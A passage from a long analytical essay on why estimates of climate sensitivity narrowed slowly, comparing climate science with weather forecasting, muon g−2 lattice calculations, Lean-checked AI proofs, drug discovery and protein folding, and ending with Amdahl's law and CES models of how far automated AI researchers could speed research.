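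The team applied the energy balance to the warming since the 1800s and lowered λ by 0.5 to allow for the pattern effect. That gave a λ of roughly 1.07 ± 0.55, or a sensitivity of 2.5 to 7.7 °C.

The third line of evidence came from two past climates. The team estimated the cooling of the last ice age at 5 ± 1 °C and the forcing at −8.4 ± 2 watts per square metre, which made about 2.5 °C the most likely sensitivity. In the Pliocene, some 3 million years ago, the planet was about 3 °C warmer than before industrialization, with carbon dioxide near 375 parts per million. The most likely sensitivity based on that period was 3.2 °C.

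To combine these, the team calculated a likelihood for each, meaning how probable the evidence would be if λ had a given value. It also needed a prior, the probability it would give each value before seeing the evidence. Bayes's rule then says, to a good approximation,

probability of λ ∝ (probability from the prior and the feedback evidence) × (likelihood of the historical evidence) × (likelihood of the past climates)

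Multiplying the likelihoods from several lines of evidence can narrow the range even when each line is weak. At a sensitivity of 6 °C, the likelihood of the ice-age evidence is about a third of its peak, and that of the Pliocene evidence is about 0.4 of its peak. Neither rules out 6 °C, but together they make it roughly an eighth as likely as the best values. Lines of evidence can also be compatible when their ranges differ. If one shows that the sensitivity is above 3 °C and another that it is below 4 °C, the answer lies between 3 and 4 °C.

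### How a shared error undoes the gain

Suppose two methods estimate climate sensitivity at 2.6 and 3.4 °C, each with a standard deviation of 1.0 °C. If their errors are independent, the best combined estimate is the average, 3.0 °C, with a standard deviation of 1/√2 °C, or about 0.71 °C. One standard deviation either way covers 2.3 to 3.7 °C, a range 29% narrower than either method gives alone.

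Suppose that both methods rely on the same doubtful assumption, which contributes an error of 0.8 °C to each. The remaining 0.6 °C of each method's error is independent of the other's (0.8² + 0.6² = 1.0²). Averaging shrinks only this independent part, as in the bias formula for model runs, so the standard deviation is √(0.8² + 0.6²/2), or 0.91 °C. Averaging therefore reduces the standard deviation by 9%, down from 29% when the methods were fully independent. With ten such methods the true error would still be 0.82 °C, while a researcher who thought them independent would report 0.32 °C.

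Sherwood and colleagues therefore searched for errors that could bias several lines of evidence in the same direction. Many of the errors they considered would instead have offsetting effects. For example, if the team had misjudged how strongly airborne particles cool the planet, the historical and ice-age estimates would probably err in opposite directions.

The team found one serious exception. If carbon dioxide itself is causing the uneven ocean warming of recent decades, the pattern may last, and both the historical and the feedback evidence would give estimates that are too high. The team estimated the size of this shared error and recalculated the 90% range from those two lines of evidence alone. The range widened from 2.2–6.9 °C to 2.1–7.4 °C. The change was small because the shared error was small compared with the rest of the error, but the team relied on its own judgement to set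 the size of the shared error.

### What set each limit

The team also repeated the calculation with evidence left out and with a different prior:

| Calculation | 66% range (°C) | 90% range (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.6–3.9 | 2.3–4.7 |
| Without feedback evidence | 2.4–4.1 | 2.0–5.2 |
| Without historical evidence | 2.3–3.7 | 2.0–4.6 |
| Without the Pliocene | 2.5–4.0 | 2.2–5.1 |
| Without the ice age | 2.6–4.1 | 2.3–5.1 |
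| Without either past climate | 2.6–4.6 | 2.2–6.4 |
| Different prior | 2.8–4.5 | 2.4–5.7 |
| Different prior, without feedback evidence | 2.8–5.2 | 2.3–6.9 |

Historical warming was the strongest evidence against a low sensitivity. The planet had already warmed by about 1 °C well before carbon dioxide doubled, which is hard to explain if the sensitivity is below 2 °C. The ice age did most to rule out high values, because a very sensitive planet should have cooled more than Earth did. In Carbon Brief's *Guest post* (2020), members of the team list what would have to be wrong for the sensitivity to lie far outside the range. A value below 1.5 °C would require an undiscovered cloud feedback that strongly cools the planet, aerosols with almost no cooling effect, and a Pliocene less warm than it appears. A value above 4.5 °C would require several errors at once in the opposite direction.

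Changing the prior raised the upper limit of the 66% range by 0.6 °C. Leaving out the evidence from both past climates raised it by 0.7 °C, and leaving out the feedback evidence raised it by only 0.2 °C. The baseline prior treats all values of each feedback as equally probable. Since sensitivity is 4/λ, this makes a high sensitivity improbable from the start. A one-degree interval around 6 °C is about a quarter as probable as one around 3 °C. The alternative prior treats every sensitivity up to 20 °C as equally probable. Sherwood and colleagues thought some readers would find that hard to justify, because it assumes in advance that the feedbacks tend to offset each other. Under that assumption, learning more about sea ice would make researchers more confident about clouds without any new observations of clouds.

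The team's more cautious range, 2.3 to 4.5 °C, takes its lower limit from the calculation without historical evidence and its upper limit from the one with the alternative prior. It is 27% narrower than the 2013 range, while the baseline range is 57% narrower. How much the team narrowed the range therefore depends a good deal on how far one trusts the baseline, which the team said it did not primarily intend as a best or consensus estimate.

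### The IPCC's use of the result, and what it took to produce

In 2021 the IPCC gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4.0 °C, close to the baseline. It weighed the same kinds of evidence but did not adopt the formal calculation. According to Sherwood and Forest, the contrast between this range and the widening spread among models was also one reason the IPCC organised projections by level of warming, which made them less dependent on the models' sensitivities. Marvel and Webb, who both worked on the 2020 assessment, still call the remaining range large in *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity* (2025).

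The assessment grew out of a 2015 workshop and took 25 authors four years. They spent much of that time in discussion, because few scientists fully understand more than one or two of the kinds of evidence involved. Specialists in clouds, ocean temperatures and ancient climates had to agree on one definition of sensitivity and on how far to trust each other's numbers.

Sherwood and Forest attribute the narrowing partly to new evidence and partly to the new method. Researchers understood cloud processes better and could now explain why historical estimates had come out so low. Computing contributed to both. Climate models showed that 20th-century warming could have been modest even if the sensitivity is high, and the comparison of effective with eventual warming relied on simulations spanning more than a thousand years. But researchers used the models mainly to interpret observations. The final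 calculation samples a few energy-balance equations, which takes very little computing compared with a climate model.

### Lewis's challenge

In 2022 Nicholas Lewis, who has written ten peer-reviewed papers on climate sensitivity, applied the same framework with different inputs and got a much lower estimate. His median was 2.16 °C, with a 66% range of 1.75 to 2.7 °C. *Important new paper challenges IPCC's claims about climate sensitivity* (2022), a post on climate scientist Judith Curry's blog, points out that most of the models in the IPCC's 2021 report have sensitivities above that range.

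Lewis (2025), in *Comment on “Opinion: Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?”*, shows how the median changed as he revised one input after another:

| Revision, in Lewis's order | Median afterwards (°C) |
|---|---|
| None (the 2020 baseline) | 3.1 |
| Computed prior and corrected likelihoods | 3.23 |
| Forcing from carbon dioxide, and ratio of eventual to effective sensitivity | 2.82 |
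| Historical temperatures and forcings other than aerosols | 2.64 |
| Ice-age cooling and forcing | 2.51 |
| Pliocene temperatures and slow feedbacks | 2.36 |
| Cloud feedback and basic heat loss | 2.19 |
| Historical aerosols and pattern effect | 2.16 |

Lewis objects to priors that researchers choose and instead computes one from the statistical model. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *Climate Sensitivity*, had already argued against computed priors. He prefers an openly subjective prior, which anyone can change, to one that nobody would have believed before doing the calculation. The dispute made little difference to the result here, because the new prior and corrected likelihoods together raised the median only slightly.

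The largest drop came from making the forcing consistent with λ. In most models λ shrinks during the first decades after a sudden increase in carbon dioxide, so a straight line through 150 years of results understates the initial forcing. Lewis argues that Sherwood and colleagues divided the full forcing by a λ taken from such a line, which made two of their three estimates about 16% too high. He also reports a coding error that made one uncertainty ten times too small, though it affected only an ancient warm period that the main result left out.

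Sherwood and Forest replied in 2024 that the alleged errors were differences of opinion with little effect on the outcome. They attributed Lewis's low result to selective use of evidence, above all his smaller pattern effect and weaker aerosol cooling. But those two revisions lowered the median by only 0.03 °C in Lewis's table, which is strong evidence against that explanation. The revisions might have had different effects if made in another order, but Lewis also found that leaving out the historical evidence would not change his median. Sherwood and Forest did not discuss the forcing adjustment, which mattered most, in their short reply.

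Even so, Lewis's narrow range is hard to accept. Every revision of the input data in the table lowers the estimate, and the range reflects only one choice for each input when others are defensible. Newer evidence is mixed. The satellite trends that Myhre and colleagues analysed count against a sensitivity near 2 °C. But *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates* contradicts both sides' assumption that the climate was less sensitive in the ice age than it is today. Both had raised their ice-age estimates to compensate, and Lewis notes that the newer finding would lower both estimates.

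Sherwood and Forest criticize studies published since 2020 more broadly, including some that agree with their results. Researchers usually account for error from limited data but not for structural uncertainty in their method. As a result, earlier studies sometimes drew barely overlapping ranges from essentially the same evidence. When nobody can show that one reasonable method is better than another, Sherwood and Forest would average the results and perhaps widen the range further, in case the methods share a fault. By that standard, they were not convinced that uncertainty had narrowed significantly since 2020.

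### Four cloud studies from 2026

Wilson Kemsley, Nowack and Ceppi (2026), in *Recent Cloud Controlling Factor Analyses Indicate Higher Climate Sensitivity*, used 21 years of satellite data to measure how clouds vary with conditions such as surface temperature, humidity and the stability of the air. They then calculated how clouds would respond if those conditions changed as climate models project. They estimated a cloud feedback of 0.64 ± 0.32 watts per square metre per degree, compared with 0.45 ± 0.54 in the 2020 assessment (both at 90% confidence).

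The climate sensitivity implied by the new feedback depends heavily on how it is calculated. When the team fitted a line through 16 models, the central estimate was 4.9 °C. A second statistical method gave 4.6 °C with those models and 3.7 °C with a larger set of 46, whose average sensitivity was already lower. When the team put the new feedback into the 2020 framework, where it was weighed against the other evidence, the estimate was 3.35 °C.

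In that last calculation the 90% range widened slightly, from 2.44 to 2.52 °C, even though the cloud feedback was better known. A stronger feedback means a smaller λ, which magnifies the errors that remain. Better evidence can therefore leave the range as wide as before if it also raises the central estimate.

Zhou, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *Observational constraints from global ice-phase fraction indicate moderate climate sensitivity*, studied how much of the water in clouds is ice. Warming turns some ice into droplets, which make clouds thicker and more reflective, so clouds with more ice today can brighten more. Across eight climate models, those with more ice showed stronger cooling from this brightening. Satellites show more ice than the models do, so Zhou and colleagues used this relationship to correct the models. The correction lowered the models' total cloud feedback from 0.54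 to 0.30, and the 2020 framework then gave a likely range for climate sensitivity of 2.5 to 3.7 °C, with a median of 3.0 °C.

The relationship held up when the team left out one model at a time, and three sets of satellite data gave similar corrections. However, eight models are very few for an emergent constraint, and all of them may misrepresent the same process. A cloud feedback of 0.30, close to the 0.27 that Lewis chose, lowered the median only to 3.0 °C, so a weak cloud feedback does not by itself produce Lewis's result.

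In *A reconciled satellite record reveals a negative low cloud feedback*, Cesana and Arouf (2026) combined satellite records with reconstructions of past weather and found that tropical low cloud has increased by 0.18% per decade since 1979. This implies a low-cloud feedback of −0.79 watts per square metre per degree, which has strongly counteracted the warming. If the relationship continues, climate sensitivity is probably lower than recent assessments suggest. But the models that best reproduced the observed low cloud and its trends had the highest sensitivities.

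Ceppi and colleagues found a marked decrease in global low cloud in recent decades and attributed most of it to human influence (summarised in *New ACP Letter*, Atmospheric Chemistry and Physics, 2026). The size of the decrease agrees with earlier estimates of how clouds respond to warming, greenhouse gases and cleaner air, so they see no conflict with current estimates of climate sensitivity.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Cesana and Arouf studied the tropics, while Ceppi and colleagues studied the whole globe. The choice of warming pattern also matters. Both Wilson Kemsley and colleagues and Cesana and Arouf relate clouds to the conditions around them, but Wilson Kemsley's team applied its relationships to the warming that models project, while Cesana and Arouf applied theirs to the warming that has occurred. Low cloud in the tropics could have increased because the eastern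 Pacific cooled, and could still shrink if that region warms later. None of the four studies settles whether it will, which is the question behind the shared error that worried Sherwood and colleagues in 2020.

### What automated researchers could do with this

Much of the work behind the 2020 assessment was reading, coding and checking, and AI systems could do far more of it than 25 people. Sherwood and colleagues used one preferred likelihood for each line of evidence and left a full set of plausible alternatives to future work. Ten disputed inputs with three defensible values each would give 59,049 versions of the calculation. The code is public and the calculation takes little computing, so the main task would be to find the alternatives in the literature and explain why each is defensible. Automated researchers could then show which disagreements affect the result. For instance, they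 could have tested the reply to Lewis by changing the aerosol and pattern-effect inputs in every possible order.

They could also trace dependence between studies. Wilson Kemsley and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both use data from the MODIS satellite instruments and overlapping generations of climate models. Wilson Kemsley and both coauthors also worked on the study of declining low cloud. These results should not count as fully independent, but nobody has measured how much they overlap. An audit of the data, models and code behind several hundred papers would help estimate the overlap and probably turn up more coding errors like the one Lewis reported.

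Such an audit might at first widen the range. Averaging over all the defensible methods brings in uncertainty that single studies leave out, and finding hidden dependence between studies reduces the gain from combining them. The new range would be more trustworthy and would show where further work could narrow it.

Someone would still have to decide how much weight each version deserves. Counting the versions that agree wouldn't settle this, because a researcher can add ten variations of a bad assumption as easily as one of a good one. Choosing a prior requires the same kind of judgment. Sherwood and Forest trace part of the dispute over priors to a disagreement about what a probability is. Some researchers treat it as what a person would bet on, others as the output of a calculation with stated assumptions. AI systems could work out the consequences of every proposed prior, and good arguments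 might bring researchers closer to agreement. But the present evidence is weak enough that the choice of prior still matters. The same data give an upper limit of 3.9 °C with one prior and 4.5 °C with another.

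## Fields in which more computing did sharpen the answer

Weather forecasts have improved steadily for decades, which Balaji credits partly to better algorithms but most of all to the growth of computing. Weather models solve much the same equations as climate models, and both fields developed on the same early computers. Weather forecasters seldom argue about priors, because the next day's observations settle most disputes.

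### Weather forecasts

*The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, a 2015 review in *Nature* by Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet, gives the usual measure of progress: forecasts for three to ten days ahead had gained about one day of useful range per decade. A six-day forecast was therefore as accurate as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. Over a similar period, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) reduced its grid spacing from 210 km in 1979 to 9 km in 2016.

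A 9 km box is still far too coarse for low cloud, so weather models also depend on approximate cloud formulas. Errors in these formulas do less harm than in climate models, because a forecast starts from the observed state of the atmosphere and runs for only days, and the errors have little time to build up. Forecasters can also check their predictions against the actual weather every day, or about 3,650 times per decade. They also don't have to predict how clouds will respond to 3 °C of global warming to make a ten-day forecast.

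Computing cannot extend forecasts indefinitely. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, a forecast of a particular day's weather is nearly worthless beyond roughly two weeks.

Neural networks now produce good weather forecasts with much less computing than physics-based models need. GenCast, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in December 2024, beat ECMWF's main set of physics-based forecasts on 97% of 1,320 measures. It makes a 15-day forecast in about eight minutes on a single chip. ECMWF began issuing forecasts from its own network, AIFS, in February 2025, alongside its physics-based ones. Both networks learned from decades of past weather, which researchers had reconstructed by fitting a physics-based model to observations, but climate emulators have no such record of a warmer planet.

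### Exponential growth in computing for steady gains

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, measured how performance rose with computing in five fields. For weather they used records from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The average error in its three-day temperature forecasts fell from 3.2 °C in 1972 to 1.7 °C in 2017. Converted to Celsius, their fitted line is

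error ≈ 2.8 − 0.18 × log₁₀(computing power)

with computing power in billions of operations per second. Each tenfold increase therefore removes about 0.18 °C of error, whether it takes a laboratory from one machine to ten or from a thousand to ten thousand. The other fields follow the same kind of line:

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing | Share of the variation in performance that computing explains |
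|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Weather, 3 to 7 days ahead | About 0.2 °C less error | 73–94% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% |

Elo is a rating system for players, and a player rated 242 points above an opponent wins about 80% of the available game points. The figure for oil is adjusted for a downward trend, because BP's success rate with a fixed amount of computing fell by 14 percentage points a year as it used up the easier sites.

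NOAA's computing grew by about 50% a year, or nearly 60-fold per decade. By the formula, that growth removes about 0.3 °C of error per decade. Forecasting one day further ahead adds slightly less than 0.3 °C of error, so the NOAA records also imply a gain of about a day per decade.

The shares in the last column probably overstate what computing did by itself, because computing and software improved together and a line fitted to their joint history cannot separate their effects. Thompson and colleagues cite an experiment showing that better software alone brought a lot of progress in chess. A modern chess program running on a 1994 desktop computer would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov, examined 200 million positions a second. The protein figure rests on only five models, and the team dropped three of the four oil companies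 it had meant to study because their data were too sparse or unreliable.

The team's case that computing caused some of the improvement doesn't depend on the fitted lines. Before NOAA buys a faster computer, for example, its staff can run a calculation for twice as long on the old one and see whether the forecast improves.

These returns diminish steeply, but progress continued because computing grew exponentially. The official range of climate sensitivity hardly changed for 34 years. Over the same length of time, growth in computing at NOAA's rate would reduce the error in a three-day forecast by about 1.1 °C. Diminishing returns alone therefore do not explain why climate models failed to converge.

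### The muon's magnetism

Particle physicists predict the magnetic strength of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron that behaves like a tiny magnet, with a calculation that superficially resembles climate modelling. It uses a grid and a supercomputer to estimate effects too complicated to work out by hand. The muon's magnetic strength, written g, would be exactly 2 if the muon did not interact with short-lived particles that appear and vanish around it. The fractional excess, (g − 2)/2, is about 0.00116592. Physicists compare the measured value with the prediction of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of known particles, because a difference could reveal undiscovered particles.

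The hardest part of the prediction is calculating the effect of quarks and gluons, which make up protons and neutrons. Physicists know the equations but cannot solve them directly, so they replace continuous space and time with a four-dimensional grid, or lattice. They average over many random samples of possible quark and gluon field configurations. Adding samples reduces the sampling error.

The grid causes a second error, and theory predicts how fast it shrinks. In common versions of the method,

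result on the grid ≈ true value + c × (grid spacing)²

where c is an unknown constant. Suppose a grid with a spacing of 0.12 femtometres (a femtometre is a millionth of a billionth of a metre) gives 660 in some unit, and one with half that spacing gives 690. Halving the spacing cuts the error to a quarter, so the difference of 30 is three quarters of the coarse grid's error. That error is 40, and the true value is 700. A third run can test the reasoning: at a spacing of 0.09 femtometres, the result should be 677.5. The technique is called Richardson extrapolation, after the same Lewis Fry Richardson who tried to calculate the weather by hand.

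Climate modellers have no such formula for cloud feedback. The feedbacks in the German model ICON changed as its grid became finer, but no theory predicts how much further they would change at 1 km or 10 m. A finer grid also changes which processes a climate model calculates and which it approximates, whereas the equations in a lattice calculation stay the same.

In 2020 and again in 2025, the Muon g−2 Theory Initiative, an international group of theorists, reviewed the lattice calculations of the largest quark and gluon effect. The average went from 7,116 ± 184 to 7,132 ± 61, in units of 10⁻¹¹. The error shrank by two thirds, and the new value was well inside the old range. Faster machines and better methods both contributed.

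This mattered because the other way to obtain the number, from measurements of colliding electrons and positrons, had given conflicting results. The 2020 prediction used those measurements, and when Fermilab near Chicago announced its first result in 2021, theory and experiment differed by 4.2 standard deviations. Many physicists hoped a new particle would explain the difference. But a lattice calculation published the same day was much closer to the measured value, and in 2023 new collision data from Novosibirsk disagreed with the older data.

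In 2025 the Theory Initiative switched to the lattice average. Its full prediction, again in units of 10⁻¹¹, was 116,592,033 ± 62, while the measured average after Fermilab's final result was 116,592,071.5 ± 14.5. The difference, about 38 ± 64, is consistent with zero. Nobody had yet explained why the collision experiments disagree, and the theoretical error was still about four times the experimental one.

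### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematicians need no observations, and in 2026 AI systems changed their field faster than any other in this section. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder writes that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. A few years earlier, people had mocked such systems for failing to multiply numbers consistently.

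The number of results does not measure their value. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) noted that submissions of new papers had doubled in less than a year in some areas of mathematics, but that their value was hard to quantify. AI has also increased the number of reported software security flaws, but the rise was generally smaller for more severe flaws.

The largest batch of results came in October, when OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems. The company had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). OpenAI reported full solutions to 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. The full solutions, about 234 in all, cover 6% of the problems attempted. Each result took the equivalent of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000.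 If the failed attempts took as much computing, the cost per problem with a result was about eleven times as high, which is still very little for a question that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades.

A success rate of 6% is useful only if someone can pick out the successes. Many of the papers came with code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof against the rules of logic. When a proof passes, it doesn't matter how many failed attempts came before it or whether the system that wrote it is reliable. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

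A Lean check can still mislead a reader about what has been proved. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard explains that AI-written code needs further tests. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), he counts about 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is an intermediate result. OpenAI had not said otherwise. Lean's core could also contain a bug, and developers had found one that summer.

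People can still do these further tests quickly. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the AI model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the Lean community certified it the next day, after checking that the formal statement matched the hypothesis, that the code compiled and proved that statement, and that the proof did not exploit a bug. Understanding why the proof works will take much longer. Also on 20 November, another mathematician posted a 940-page human-written draft proof of the hypothesis, and readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

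Most open problems remain unsolved. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 problems that were open in August 2026 and gave five AI systems $300 per problem to settle each one in Lean. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%). More computing produces more attempts, and a reliable check lets researchers keep the few that succeed, but neither guarantees that a given problem will be solved.

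### Drug discovery and tests that predict poorly

Pharmaceutical researchers also make huge numbers of attempts, but have no check as good as Lean. According to *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016), the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster. Yet between 1950 and 2010 the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly 100-fold, mostly because of the cost of failures.

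They explain this with a model in which every candidate drug has two scores, one for its result in a laboratory test and one for how well it would do in patients. They call the correlation between the scores the test's predictive validity, which is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a useless one. Researchers see only the laboratory score and advance the candidates that do best on it.

Suppose one candidate in 100 would succeed in patients, and a laboratory test has a correlation of 0.4 with success. If researchers advance the top candidate in every 1,000, its modeled chance of succeeding is 14%. Testing ten times as many and advancing the top one in 10,000 raises that chance to 21%. Testing only 1,000 but raising the correlation to 0.5 gives 23%. A correlation of 0.6 gives 35%, while a hundredfold increase in testing at the original correlation gives only 28%. With a very poor test, whose correlation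 is 0.1, ten times as much testing raises the chance from 2.3% to 2.6%.

Adding more mediocre tests doesn't make up for this either. In one of Scannell and Bosley's examples, the best 100 of 1,000 drug candidates are good enough, and each test passes the best tenth on its own score. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 finds about 71 of the 100 good drugs. Two tests in a row find about 30 if the correlations are all 0.7, and three find about 14 if they are all 0.6. The candidates that pass the single good test are also more likely to be good than those that pass two or three weaker ones.

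The tests in this example are correlated with each other as well as with the truth, so they share some errors. A second test can make the selection worse if it agrees closely with the first but poorly with results in patients. Repeating a test reduces the scatter in its results, as more runs do for a climate model, but the results can still be wrong about patients. The same concern applies to benchmarks for AI alignment.

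According to the formula, a decline in predictive validity could have cancelled the gains in speed, but hardly anyone has measured the correlations needed to tell whether it did. Scannell and Bosley hypothesize that validity would decline because good tests lead to good treatments, after which researchers move on to diseases for which they have only poor tests. They attribute a rise in drug approvals from about 2012 to better tests for some cancers and rare genetic diseases.

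Other evidence suggests that many laboratory results are poor guides. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)*, a 2023 review, cites estimates that other laboratories could not reproduce 75 to 90% of preclinical findings from prominent journals. It also reports that only about a third of highly cited animal studies led to randomised trials in people.

### Conditions for sharper answers

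Four conditions account for most of the difference between these fields: whether researchers know the equations, whether they can reduce the error predictably, whether they can check an answer quickly and independently, and whether they have enough data of the right kind. A check is independent if nobody used its result to produce the answer. For example, past warming is not an independent check on a climate model that modellers have tuned to match it.

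| Question | Known equations | Controllable error | Quick, independent check | Enough relevant data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next week's weather | Mostly; clouds are approximate | Partly | Yes, every day | Yes |
| The muon's magnetism | Yes | Yes | Other lattice groups; experiments take years | Few data needed |
| Whether a theorem is true | Yes, the rules of logic | No approximation to control | Yes, once someone writes a formal proof | None needed |
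| Whether a drug works in patients | No | No | No, trials take years | Rarely |
| Climate sensitivity | For air motion, but not for clouds | Not for clouds | No | No, records are short or indirect |

The conditions can partly substitute for each other. Lattice physicists waited years for Fermilab's final measurement, but they could judge their accuracy in the meantime because they knew how the grid error should shrink as the grid got finer. Weather forecasters lack a comparable formula for clouds and make up for it by checking their forecasts daily. Climate scientists have neither a formula nor daily checks for cloud feedback, and drug researchers are in a similar position until a trial ends.

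Protein structure prediction is a useful test of the list because it succeeded without meeting two of the conditions. A protein is a chain that folds into a particular shape, and an average-sized one could take perhaps 10³⁰⁰ shapes. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem for single proteins in 2020. It is a neural network that learned from known structures rather than calculating the folding from physical laws, although the underlying physics is known in principle. Its developers also had no formula for how its error would shrink with more computing.

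Researchers predicting protein structures had data and a good way to check their predictions. Laboratories had spent about half a century determining structures by experiment, and a public database held some 170,000 of them. Every two years, a contest called CASP asked teams to predict structures that laboratories had determined but not yet published, so teams could not tune their models to the answers. AlphaFold 2 had a median score of about 92 out of 100, close to the accuracy of experiments.

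Researchers can therefore do without known equations if they have enough examples that resemble the cases they want to predict. AlphaFold 2's weaknesses also fit this account, since its accuracy drops for proteins with few known relatives. It still needed the slow observations, but laboratories had finished most of them before the network was built.

Success also depends on which question researchers ask. Knowing a protein's shape helps chemists design a molecule that binds to it, but they can't tell from the shape whether binding will cure a patient. According to Scannell and Bosley, databases of protein structures grew 300-fold in 25 years while the cost of each new drug kept rising.

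## What automated researchers would add that faster computers did not

Climate science may be a poor guide to AI-accelerated research, because the added input there was computing power. People still had to question the cloud formulas, notice that two studies shared a data set, and think of new uses for old measurements. Automated researchers would add more of this thinking, which could matter more than any number of extra runs. A person who finds a faulty formula can remove an error that every run shares. The 2020 assessment supports this objection, since it narrowed the range mainly through reading and argument.

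The usual reply is that climate science gained researchers too. Nobody seems to have counted the people working on climate sensitivity, but publications give a rough measure of the growth. *Climate Change Research in View of Bibliometrics* (Haunschild, Bornmann and Marx, 2016) counted about 222,000 papers on climate change from 1980 to 2014 and found that the number doubled every five to six years. At that rate, output grew between 50- and 110-fold over the 34 years in which the official range for climate sensitivity hardly changed. Paper counts exaggerate the growth in labour on this question, because many of the papers concern ecosystems or the effects of warming, and researchers may also publish more than they used to. Still, research labour clearly grew a great deal, though far less than computing, which grew by a factor of millions.

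The reply only partly answers the objection. Adding people to a field doesn't produce many who understand clouds, ocean heat and ancient climates together, and the 2020 team spent years of discussion making up for that. An AI system could know all of those literatures, and a thousand copies of it could share what they found. But the 2020 team also relied on cloud observations that Charney's group did not have, and more thinking can only extract what existing records contain, not lengthen them. Other fields have similar limits. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* notes that research may require technical equipment and laboratories as well as researchers. How much automation would speed up a field therefore depends on how well extra thinking can replace the inputs that stay fixed.

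### How waiting limits a faster researcher

Suppose nobody can speed up a share w of a project's original duration, and the rest runs s times faster. Then

speed-up of the whole project = 1/(w + (1 − w)/s)

The part of a project that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole project can go, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law. A ten-year project might include three years of waiting, perhaps for an instrument to collect data. If automated researchers do the other seven years of work 50 times faster, that work takes 51 days. The waiting still takes three years, so the project takes 3.14 years and is 3.2 times faster. Even with infinitely fast researchers it would take three years, so the speed-up can't exceed about 3.3 times.

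The result depends heavily on w. When w is 10%, the same researchers finish 8.5 times faster, and when it is 1%, they finish 34 times faster. In the ten-year project, making the researchers 500 times faster instead of 50 would save about six weeks. Halving the waiting would save a year and a half and nearly double the overall speed-up, to 6.1 times.

Automated researchers would therefore gain most by redesigning projects to involve less waiting. People already do this, as the Hamburg modellers did with their overnight test of climate sensitivity. No such shortcut exists for a satellite trend that needs another 26 years of data, because nearly all of the project's time is spent waiting for that data.

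The formula assumes faster researchers do the same work as before. But they might use the waiting time to plan better experiments, and a field can run many projects at once. Both would increase what the field learns per year, even if no project finished sooner than the formula allows.

### When one input stays fixed

Economists have a more general formula for inputs that can partly replace each other, called a constant-elasticity production function. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, applies it to AI research:

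Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of progress in AI software, K is the computing available for research, and L is cognitive labour. All three equal 1 today. α is the weight on computing, and ρ measures how easily computing and labour can replace each other.

If α is 0.5, ρ is −0.2 and computing stays at 1, ten times as much labour makes L^ρ equal to 10^(−0.2), or 0.63. The bracket is the average of 1 and 0.63, which is 0.82. Raising it to the power 1/ρ, or −5, gives a pace 2.8 times today's. As labour grows without limit, L^ρ approaches zero, the bracket approaches 0.5, and the pace approaches 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's. With these values, progress can't exceed that pace, no matter how many AI researchers there are or how clever they become.

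Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, which is 1/(1 − ρ). An elasticity of 0.5 means that when the relative price of one input falls by 1%, firms use about 0.5% more of it relative to the other. The table shows how the pace of research depends on the elasticity when the weights are equal and computing is fixed.

| ρ | Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Limit |
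|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |

Amdahl's law is the same function with ρ set to −1 and α equal to the share of waiting. The general version allows for researchers who partly make up for a shortage by thinking, and small changes in ρ change the limit enormously. Even the most ambitious scenarios keep some fixed input. In Anthropic's published scenario of full self-improvement, only computing limits the pace of progress, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

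### Two estimates from the same data

Sceptics of a rapid acceleration use an elasticity of 0.7 from studies of US manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a limit of about six times today's pace. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research itself. Their data covered OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. If computing can easily replace labour, a company should buy much more computing per employee when computing gets cheaper relative to wages. The companies did, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58. With an elasticity that high, the pace of research has no ceiling even if computing stays fixed.

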